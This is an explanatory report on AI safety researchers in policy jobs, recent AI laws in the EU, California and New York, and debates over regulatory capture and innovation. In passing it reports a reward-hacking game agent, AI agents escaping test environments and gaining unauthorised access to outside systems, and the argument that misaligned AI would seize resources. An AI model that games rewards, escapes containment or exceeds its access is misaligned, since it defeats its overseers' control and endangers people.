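# AI safety researchers in policy roles, and what AI regulation does to innovation

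## Who counts as an AI safety researcher, and which rules are at issue

AI safety researchers are people who work to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some now hold policy roles, which are jobs in government, legislatures or think tanks where they draft, advise on or carry out policy. Over the same few years, the European Union, California and New York have passed AI laws, and the US federal government has tried to limit state regulation. Critics connect the two developments and expect the rules to slow innovation. Defenders answer that governments are short of technical staff and that the rules cost firms little.

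Much of this argument goes wrong because people use the same terms for different things. A "safety researcher" may be an engineer who studies neural networks or a lawyer funded by a foundation. "AI regulation" may mean a European rule on hiring software or a California rule that applies only to the few companies training the largest models. Evidence about one of those rules often doesn't apply to the other.

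### Existential risk and the money behind the field

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) summarises the usual argument that AI poses such a risk. The argument is that as systems grow more capable, they will act with more agency, taking long sequences of actions towards distant goals without supervision. Some of those goals will probably conflict with human welfare, because developers cannot yet specify what they want precisely enough. Since resources help with almost any goal, a system with the wrong goal would have reason to gather them in ways that harm people. An example from reinforcement learning, which trains software by reward, supports the second step. In 2016 OpenAI researchers rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle a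 lagoon hitting the same targets without finishing the race.

A boat in a video game is weak evidence about systems that could outwit their operators, but politicians now have other cases to cite. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a press release from Representative Jay Obernolte's office, his colleague Erin Houchin pointed to an advanced system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. Many safety researchers also worry about misuse, such as help with biological weapons, a danger that does not depend on the machine having goals.

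Much of the field's money and many of its people came through effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, a *Fortune* article by Forlini and Beatrice Nolan (2026), traces the movement to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities, which at first meant comparing lives saved per dollar. By the same reasoning, if a catastrophe would kill everyone now alive and prevent all future generations, even a tiny cut in its probability is worth more than almost anything else a donor could fund, provided one believes the probability and gives future people full weight. Many adherents accepted this argument and went to work on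 AI safety, a good number of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The movement's main funder, Open Philanthropy, also began making grants on AI risk in the mid-2010s. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has paid for technical research, university centres, think tanks and placement fellowships, in which a nonprofit selects, trains and pays people to work in government offices or think tanks. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, which could have legal consequences for groups the funder supports. In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an AI safety worker with the username ethanelasky (2026) reports hearing of draft bill language that would bar organisations funded by lab-affiliated donors from becoming government-licensed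 evaluators of AI models. The report rests on private conversations, so the wording may never reach a bill.

Safety research in this sense covers only some of the harms AI causes. A separate community, focused on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, studies harms that existing systems already cause, such as biased decisions, misinformation, breaches of privacy, and the use of artists' work as training data without consent. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the split is arbitrary. They suspect most safety researchers would accept a definition of their field as the prevention of harm from AI, which includes bias. In practice, though, the same researchers treat work on bias as marginal. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want both communities present when governments discuss AI safety. They are proposing a broader meaning for "safety", but in the dispute over policy jobs nearly everyone uses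 "safety researcher" for people concerned with severe harm from advanced systems, and mostly for those who take existential risk seriously.

### Researchers, policy specialists and grantees

Three groups of people get run together here.

*Technical safety researchers* study the models themselves. They test whether a system can do dangerous things, trace the computations inside it, and look for ways to supervise systems with more knowledge than the people supervising them. In one proposed method of supervision, two copies of a model debate an answer and a person judges.

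*Policy specialists who share the concern* are lawyers, economists, political scientists and former officials. They work on audits, liability or export controls because they expect severe harm from advanced AI, and most have never trained a model.

*Grantees who may not share it* get their money from the same funders. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, for instance, began in 2019 with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. It employs analysts who study semiconductors and China's technical workforce. Its definition of AI safety, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, concerns unintended behaviour in machine-learning systems and does not mention extinction. Its employees may consider existential risk urgent or far-fetched, or may have no view on it.

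The groups overlap, since a technical researcher can take a funded fellowship. Counting people by funder will class sceptics as believers, while counting them by research record will leave out the lawyers, who probably do more of the drafting. Anyone who gives a figure for "safety people in government" needs to say how they decided whom to count.

The jobs also differ, mainly in what their holders can decide. Government officials carry out policy under powers that a legislature or a president has given them. Some test models at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) or at its American counterpart, CAISI (CAISSI since autumn 2026). In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the American division as tiny and without a permanent leader. Legislative staff have no vote, but ethanelasky argues that they matter a great deal because members of Congress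 rely on them for expertise and they sometimes write a bill or an amendment themselves. The post urges safety researchers to talk to staffers, so ethanelasky has some interest in making staffers sound open to persuasion. Think-tank employees have no formal power and supply text and advice to people who do. Company policy teams do similar work for an employer with a stake in the outcome. A researcher who moves from Anthropic's laboratory to its policy team has entered politics but has not taken a policy role in the public sense.

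### The rules as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, as described in *The Adoption of AI and the Threat to Innovation*, a critical note by Bentata and Bouzou (2026) for the Montreal Economic Institute. The Act bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. It imposes heavy documentation and risk-management duties on "high-risk" uses such as recruitment, requires disclosure for chatbots and content generators, and leaves other uses alone. A separate part covers general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots.

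Businesses complain most about the high-risk duties, which do not yet apply. The European Union postponed them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its recitals, technical standards and national authorities were both late, which had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The law firm Cooley says the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. The regulation also tightened the rules in one respect, by banning AI systems that produce non-consensual sexual deepfakes. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates.

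California and New York regulate far fewer companies. Both states' laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue have the heavier duties. California's SB 53 came first. New York's RAISE Act was broader when the legislature passed it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul objected that the draft lacked "adequate specificity" and obtained amendments that bring it close to California's law, and the state's financial regulator will write and enforce the detailed rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE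 Act to Align More Closely with California* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. Two other law firms cover the details: Alston & Bird gives SB 53's dates, and Davis Polk summarises the RAISE Act's final duties.

Colorado's 2024 act, by contrast, dealt with algorithmic discrimination, a present harm. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a lighter law based on notices to consumers. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State* (2026) describes the episode.

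No federal statute overrides state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states whose laws it judges onerous. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's as void where they conflict with federal rules. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes a June order that encourages developers to give the government early access to frontier models and expressly disclaims any licensing regime. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News'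 *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Congress may settle the matter with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports from large developers, and would bar states from adding their own requirements in those areas. The bill has been referred to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that a Utah legislator objected to the bill overriding state laws for three years, saying this was too long for a technology that changes so fast. One sponsor, Lori Trahan, now proposes letting stricter state laws survive. Unless it passes, the bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

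| Rule | What it demands | From when | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: bans | No social scoring or manipulative systems; later also no sexual deepfake or child-abuse generators | 2 Feb 2025; additions 2 Dec 2026 | European Commission |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Technical documentation; risk assessment for the most capable | 2 Aug 2025; enforcement 2 Aug 2026 | European Commission |
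| EU AI Act: transparency | Disclosure of AI interaction; marking of synthetic content | 2 Aug 2026; marking by some older systems 2 Dec 2026 | European Commission |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Risk management and documentation in hiring, education, policing and similar fields | 2 Dec 2027 (originally 2 Aug 2026) | European Commission |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | Similar duties for AI inside products that already have EU safety rules | 2 Aug 2028 (originally 2 Aug 2027) | European Commission |
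| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | 1 Jan 2026 | Alston & Bird |
| New York RAISE Act | Filed disclosures, published risk documents, incident reports | 1 Jan 2027 | Davis Polk |
| Federal order on state laws | Nothing from firms; agencies to contest state AI laws | 11 Dec 2025 | Federal Register |
| Federal order on frontier models | Voluntary early access for government | 2 June 2026 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
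| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Risk frameworks, audits, incident reports; limits on state laws | Pending since 23 July 2026 | LegiScan |

SB 53, the RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and part of the EU's general-purpose rules address catastrophic harm from the most capable models, which is safety researchers' main concern. The EU AI Act's high-risk rules mostly address present harms. If the paperwork those high-risk rules require deterred European start-ups, that would be a real drawback of the Act, but it would be weak evidence of how safety researchers have affected innovation.

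### Measuring innovation and productivity

Innovation means new or improved products and processes. Economists cannot count these directly, so they measure things that tend to accompany them. Patents are public and dated, but much software is never patented, and a trivial patent counts the same as an important one. The number of new firms shows whether entrepreneurs think a market is worth entering, but it leaves out innovation inside existing companies, and a Parisian founder's firm may be counted as American if it is incorporated in Delaware. Venture investment responds quickly to news, including news about interest rates, and a few very large deals can dominate a year's total. Research spending measures effort, which may not lead to new products or processes.

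Definitions can also make investment figures misleading. Bentata and Bouzou, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index, put private AI investment in 2024 at $29 billion in the United States and $1.5 billion in Europe. The index's total for the United States was $109 billion; the smaller figure appears to cover only generative AI. Europe lags on either count, but the lag predates nearly all of the AI Act's obligations, so it cannot by itself show what the Act did.

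Productivity is output per unit of input, usually per hour worked. A broader version, total factor productivity, measures the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Bentata and Bouzou quote a cautious estimate that AI will raise productivity by 0.53% over ten years, alongside a 14% gain among support workers. These figures are compatible because the first covers a whole economy and the second a single kind of job. Both sorts of measure capture free services and quality poorly, and firms often spend years reorganising before a new technology makes them more productive. The measures also understate the benefits of safety rules. Compliance cost, meaning the money, staff and delay a firm needs to meet a rule, raises measured input, but preventing an accident adds nothing to measured output in the year the accident would have happened.

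To separate the effect of a law from everything else going on, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change over the same period in a group that is not. Suppose a country had 100 new AI firms in the year before its AI law and 110 in the year after, while a neighbour without such a law went from 80 to 100. The regulated country grew, and it still leads its neighbour, so the law looks harmless. The calculation gives a different answer:

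(110 − 100) − (100 − 80) = −10

The estimated loss of ten firms assumes that without the law the country would have gained 20 firms, as its neighbour did. If the two countries would instead have grown by the same percentage, the country would have reached 125 firms, and the estimated loss is 15. Researchers check the assumption by seeing whether the number of firms in the two countries followed similar trends in earlier years. This helps, but cannot prove that the trends would have stayed similar without the law.

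Synthetic control compares the regulated place with a weighted average of unregulated places instead of a single neighbour. Researchers choose the weights so that the average closely matches the regulated place before the rule. The difference between the two afterwards is the estimated effect.

Two problems make both methods harder to use on AI law. First, firms may change course after a rule is announced but before it applies, which economists call an anticipation effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its last high-risk duties begin in 2028, so a researcher has to choose when the "before" period ends. Second, the Act also binds American companies that sell in Europe. If it slows them too, using them as the comparison group will make the estimated effect too small.

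## Three views of safety researchers in government and of AI regulation

Better measurement would settle only part of this dispute, because the people in it also disagree about whose interests the safety researchers in government serve and whether the danger they warn of is real. Officials in the Trump administration and several technology investors say that an organised, well-funded network has captured AI policy, and that its rules would help China. Legal scholars defend the rules, and nonprofits that place technical staff in government defend the hiring. Other critics, many of them on the left, think the network serves the leading AI companies or draws attention away from harms AI is already doing.

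### A network whose rules would help China

The best-known advocate of the first position is David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of the "All-In" podcast. He spent a year as President Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers. According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), Sacks helped build the administration's AI agenda around moving fast, removing regulatory barriers, and treating China as the main threat, ahead of any catastrophe AI might cause.

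As part of his case, Sacks said in November 2025 that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture. She has documented hundreds of groups that promote strict regulation of advanced AI or a moratorium on it. She argues that much of their money comes from a few donors in or near effective altruism: Moskovitz; Jaan Tallinn of Skype; Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and is now in prison for fraud. Open Philanthropy gave by far the most. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the movement is "top down" and has no real grassroots.

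Weiss-Blatt's billion covers efforts to study existential risk as well as reduce it, so a good deal of it presumably paid for research. Sacks treats it as the budget of a publicity campaign. He also cites polling in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he blames "propaganda money" for the difference. China and the United States differ in so many other ways that the poll can't show that the money caused the gap. The evidence for the concentration of donors is much stronger.

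Sacks also objects to what he believes the network wants. On his podcast in March 2026 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to bend public rules to serve an organised private interest. MRC Free Speech America (2026) quotes him as saying that the company wants a "permissioning regime", in which developers would need Washington's approval to release a new model and chipmakers would need it to sell AI chips anywhere in the world. Besides doing the paperwork, a developer seeking this kind of approval has to wait without knowing how long officials will take or what they will ask for, while its competitors abroad carry on.

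This argument has already changed a policy. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House, and officials drew up a plan to review frontier models for 90 days before release. Basu reports that Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and could slow American labs while China raced ahead. Trump weakened the plan, and the order he signed in June asks developers only for voluntary early access. If a lab releases a major model every six months, a 90-day review takes up half the time between releases, although the lab's researchers can work on the next model during the review.

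People who accept that AI is dangerous can still make the China argument. Suppose an advanced model could escape human control. If American rules delay American labs by a year, and a Chinese lab then builds the same model with fewer precautions, the world has run the same risk and the United States has also lost its lead. On this reasoning, only a rule that also binds China can reduce the danger. Trump goes much further and denies that there is any danger.

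### The campaign against effective altruism in 2026

In September 2026 the administration began attacking the movement directly. Early that month Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that the labs were gambling with human survival. Within days the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Trump responded on 14 September in a call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, during Huang's live interview at the "All-In" podcast's summit. Trump said "The robots will not be taking over" and called the whole thing a hoax (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

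The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Forlini reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the American military into submission. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how officials used memes to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

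A week later, a memo against effective altruism was circulating in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work in the White House. The adviser wrote that the movement had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that it ranks foreigners above citizens and "future hypothetical people over the living". The last phrase is a hostile description of the movement's case for giving future generations full weight. The memo names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela, as founders of the network. Dario has insisted he is not a member, and Daniela said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term.

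The movement is easy to attack. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70% leaned left and the average age was 32. Forlini sees the campaign as an attempt to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation, and adds that the administration fears a slowdown would hurt the stock market, which AI shares have driven up. If that was the aim, the early results were poor. In a *Politico* poll from about that time, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

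Two longer articles try to show how the network operates. One is *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), by the Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that opposes what it sees as online censorship. The article describes a loop in which AI companies commission safety evaluations, safety organisations produce and interpret alarming incidents, and philanthropists subsidise journalists who cover the risks. It argues that the resulting fear strengthens the case for giving evaluators more power, so the people who defined the danger also get to judge it.

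The foundation worries mainly about free speech, and less about innovation. It compares AI safety to "trust and safety", the field that set and enforced rules on what people could post on social media. One of its examples is Aviv Ovadya, who advised OpenAI on a programme for public participation in setting AI rules. In 2021 he had suggested to Facebook's Oversight Board alternatives to banning or restoring Trump's account, such as delaying his posts by seven days. The foundation fears that whoever decides which AI systems count as "safe" will also influence what those systems tell people.

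The other article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), appeared in the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper. It starts on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had broken out of a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", and Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of the leading American labs asked the government to slow automated AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

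Wang finds links to effective altruism at several points in this sequence. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support. One of Guidelight's leaders had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's foundation. Anthropic was the largest contributor to Obernolte's campaign committee and the second largest to Lieu's. These facts can be checked, and they show that the people involved belong to the same networks. Wang's larger claim, that the effort was premeditated, is an inference from them. The article calls Obernolte's July bill an "amended version", which means an earlier draft existed before the incident became public.

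Some people with no connection to the administration share this suspicion. One is Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build human-level AI. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) says that Coxon belonged to an organised ideological group before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, and that his resignation was part of a practised media strategy. Goertzel also thinks Coxon's fears are heartfelt. Much of the argument about motives wrongly assumes that a sincere person can't also have a press operation behind him.

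In response to the accusations, Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, says the field is more fragmented than Sacks and Weiss-Blatt suggest, with hundreds of organisations that share a vocabulary but don't necessarily coordinate. He also argues that the donors are unlikely to have caused public distrust of AI, because most people who distrust it worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, subjects the donors don't talk about.

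Others question the accusers' motives. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, grants that many well-funded groups are trying to warn the public about AI, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. But he says industry insiders and political groups are promoting the charge of a paid conspiracy for reasons of their own. These groups have money too; Basu reports that Sacks has endorsed a midterm election operation of more than $100 million to advance Trump's AI agenda and punish candidates who favour tougher rules.

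### Scarce expertise and well-designed rules

The defence of safety researchers in government starts from the fact that lawmakers have to make rules for a technology few people in their offices have worked on. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) describes AI as advancing faster than lawmakers can understand it, let alone regulate it, as social media and the gig economy did earlier. The article profiles the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a placement fellowship and wants to create a steady supply of public servants who know the technology.

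AI regulation requires someone to decide whether 10^26 operations is a sensible threshold for a frontier model, and to notice what is missing from a developer's risk report. A generalist legislative aide can't easily do either, and a company's own engineers have an interest in the outcome.

Defenders can also use this to answer the charge of a network. Scribner notes that groups with links to effective altruism had funded work on AI safety for years. A government looking for people who had already studied the risks would therefore find many who were funded by these groups, whether or not anyone had planned it. Ruling them all out would leave officials with industry staff, or with newcomers who would need time to learn the subject.

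Horizon's supporters measure its success by whether fellows stay in policy or public service. Founders Pledge, which assesses charities for donors, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had completed the programme went on to do so. A donor who wants more expertise in government would consider this an excellent result, while Sacks would see a permanent foothold. The figure fits both readings, so it can't be used to choose between them.

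Another group of scholars defends regulation itself. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, makes the most developed argument. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) accepts that European technology companies are far behind American ones. She writes that European firms account for less than 4% of the market value of the world's 70 largest platforms, and American firms for 73%. But she disputes the usual explanation, that Europe regulates its technology companies and America mostly doesn't.

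Europe and the United States differ in other respects that matter to a young company, and Bradford argues that four of these explain most of the gap. The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025) summarises them:

- **A fragmented market.** Member states apply even common EU rules differently, so a firm that wants to grow across Europe has to deal with many national systems.
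- **Shallow capital markets.** European start-ups rely heavily on bank loans, and banks avoid the sort of risk that American venture investors look for.
- **Harsh bankruptcy law.** Failure costs a European founder more, which discourages risky ventures, and a cautious business culture adds to the effect.
- **Weak immigration policy.** The EU has no single visa scheme that would let skilled foreigners work anywhere in it.

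If she is right, repealing Europe's digital rules would do little to help its technology companies, and the United States could adopt stronger privacy rules without losing its investors or immigrants.

Her argument shows that one can explain the gap without blaming regulation. It doesn't show that regulation contributed nothing, and she acknowledges that digital rules sometimes impede innovation. Her example of a rule that encouraged innovation could also support the view that regulation protects big firms. In response to the GDPR, Europe's privacy regulation, Apple launched a feature that lets people stop apps from tracking them. Many users wanted this feature, but Apple could still use the data that the apps had lost, so the rule left Apple with an advantage in advertising.

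Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, challenges the China argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He calls the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He points out that this belief is right only if the lead gained by deregulating lasts, oversight slows developers a great deal, and the country ends up safer overall after counting the accidents and misuse that oversight would have prevented.

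On the first assumption, Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. AI knowledge spreads quickly because developers publish models, models leak, and researchers change jobs. A country that deregulates therefore accepts lasting risks for a lead of a few months. Sacks could draw the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, since a short delay matters most when two competitors are nearly even.

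On the second, Abiri disputes the view that AI developers in China can do as they like. Since 2023, binding rules have required Chinese companies to pass a security assessment before releasing certain AI services to the public. Baidu had to hold back its ERNIE chatbot for about six months while regulators finished their assessment. These rules make it harder to argue that American regulation would handicap only American companies. But the ERNIE delay is also the kind of effect Sacks predicts from safety reviews. Abiri replies that most of the leading Chinese models passed within weeks once the documentation was standardised.

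He takes this as evidence that, in general, how a government regulates matters far more than whether it does. Firms can plan around a known procedure with a fixed timetable, but not around vague liability or sporadic enforcement. He finds similar patterns in financial technology, environmental standards and drug approval, but concedes that the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010 imposed heavy costs, especially on small banks.

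Abiri thinks deregulation would make every country less secure. It would remove checks on AI-made disinformation in the near term and on AI help with biological weapons a little later. In the long run, it would push developers to release systems that nobody can control. Since each government's haste would give the others a reason to hurry, they would all end up with weaker safeguards.

The Bradford and Abiri position is hard to test because it depends on the phrase "well-designed". If people call a rule badly designed only after it has proved burdensome, no evidence could count against the claim that well-designed rules impose little burden. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to say beforehand what good design consists of. Abiri partly does this with his fixed timetables and standard documents.

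### Serving the AI companies, or crowding out present harms

In October 2023 *Politico* published an investigation into Open Philanthropy's influence in Washington, and critics have drawn on it ever since. Lazzaro (2023) summarises the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer was then leading Congress's inquiry into AI regulation, and his three main lieutenants, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related issue. So did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI developers and whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI.

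Other fellows worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and on two congressional committees that help write AI rules. This was legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people who work in Congress or the federal government. Many of *Politico*'s sources still saw a conflict of interest, because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, companies that new rules would govern.

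The critics quoted in *Politico* expected a different harm from the one Sacks describes. They argued that Congress can pass only so many laws on any subject, so if advisers fill its time with catastrophes that may happen in ten years, it will not get round to rules on matters such as bias or privacy that would restrict companies now. The fellows would then leave the industry with *less* regulation than it would otherwise have faced. Lazzaro also compares the fellowships with ordinary lobbying, on which Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million in 2022. The salaries of a dozen or so fellows come to a small fraction of that, but the fellows work inside the offices where lobbyists have to ask for meetings.

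In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, published the same month, Matsakis (2023) reported that several well-funded AI policy groups had appeared in the capital within months, most of them linked to effective altruism. According to Semafor, Open Philanthropy had by then spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models. But some of the new groups wanted limits on the development of advanced models. A company trying to build those models has no obvious reason to want that, so the think tanks can't simply have been acting on the labs' behalf.

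Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Their 2024 article *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* examines how the community decides what it knows, looking at web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer might find the field through a forum, take career advice from its members, rely on their forecasts, and win a prize that they judge. Someone with this background would arrive in a Senate office with a firm sense of which harms matter, having met few colleagues who would dispute it. The same is true to some extent of economists or public health officials, but AI safety bothers critics because it is young, a handful of donors pay for much of it, and its central claims are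 hard to check.

Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, uses satire to make the case about present harms. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) recalls that drone regulation came out of a long, boring, bureaucratic process in which aviation safety experts and aeronautical engineers spent years on realistic dangers, such as drones hitting passenger jets or falling on people. Greenwood then imagines a government that instead pays recent graduates and bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people.

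The comparison is unfair, since safety researchers can now point to AI agents breaking out of a test environment, but it exposes a gap in the argument for hiring them. Greenwood agrees that governments need technical people but disagrees about which ones. Engineers who investigate accidents, auditors who test hiring software and specialists in product safety all have relevant skills, and most of them have no particular view about extinction. The shortage of expertise therefore doesn't justify hiring mainly from one movement.

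Other critics focus on wealth. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it let them justify hoarding their money. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and expects its share sale to bring the movement billions of dollars. If so, groups that want AI companies restrained will depend on the financial success of one of those companies.

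Connor Williams (2026) objects to the same closeness but comes to a different conclusion. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* argues that the movement has grown too close to the companies and too open to handing the future over to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Greenwood thinks effective altruists worry too much about superintelligence, whereas Williams thinks they are in no position to stop the companies building it. The two could agree to get effective altruists out of policy jobs, but they would probably want quite different replacements.

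### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sacks says both that Anthropic wants rules for ideological reasons and that it wants them to shut out competitors, though he has wavered between these explanations. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* portrays him as thinking the company cynically backs rules that would stifle newcomers. On his podcast in March 2026, he allowed that its reasons might be ideological. A well-known economic model shows how the two explanations could both be true of the same rule.

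The economist Bruce Yandle proposed the model in 1983 and named it "bootleggers and Baptists", after laws in the American South that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they sincerely believed drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the laws because they closed every legal competitor for one day a week. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable public reason for the ban, and the bootleggers, who profited from it, could reward politicians for keeping it in place.

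The bootleggers benefited because the law stopped legal sales on Sundays without restricting drinking itself. A ban that really kept people sober would have ruined them. So besides the strange alliance, the model predicts that when moral campaigners and self-interested firms want the same rule, the firms will work for a version that hurts their competitors more than it hurts them.

A fixed compliance cost is very effective at protecting large companies from smaller competitors. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $2 million a year on licences and audits. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, and 20% for a start-up that takes in $10 million. The large company might gladly pay if the rule kept a few such start-ups out of its market.

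In a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the model to AI. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation shielded them from start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen now sits on the president's science council with Sacks. Critics on the left often make a similar argument about licensing, though they rarely share his wish for fewer rules.

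The model also applies to opponents of regulation. Investors in AI companies stand to gain if there are no rules. They have allies who oppose regulation out of patriotism or concern for free speech, motives that appeal to the public more than profit does. Johnston makes roughly this complaint about the backlash of September 2026.

A rule that fits the model can still be good. Sunday closing may have reduced drunkenness regardless of who made money from it. The model is useful for checking for self-interest, by looking at whom a rule spares. For instance, the revenue thresholds in the California and New York laws spare start-ups the heavier duties. A large company that wanted to burden start-ups would try to lower or remove those thresholds.

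### Where the views are compatible

Sacks and the critics on the left agree that a few donors pay for much of the field, that people they fund work in influential offices, and that the movement has close ties to Anthropic. Some Democrats criticize the movement as harshly as anyone in the White House. Curi and Caputo quote a Democratic donor, who has invested in an AI company, calling its beliefs crazy and dangerous. But Sacks thinks there would have been fewer rules without the network, while the critics in *Politico* think there would have been more, or at least more that affect products already on sale. Both could be right if the network has encouraged laws on frontier models and displaced laws on bias and privacy.

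A shortage of technical staff is also compatible with capture, and probably makes it easier, because a congressional office with no other AI specialists has to rely on a fellow's advice without being able to compare it with anyone else's. So Horizon may be right that lawmakers need its fellows, and its critics are still right to ask who selects and pays them.

Bradford defends privacy, competition and content rules, which are close to what critics of the movement's focus on extinction would like Congress to pass. She wrote before any law on frontier models had taken effect. A reader can accept everything in her article and still oppose a licensing system for advanced AI, or think that effective altruists have too much influence in Washington.

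Some of the disagreements are real, though, including whether serious rules on AI slow companies substantially and whether the chance of a catastrophe is large enough to justify some delay. Counting fellows or studying patents won't settle the second question, but evidence can help more with the others. Few of the people involved have stated testable predictions, so the predictions in the table below are inferred from their arguments.

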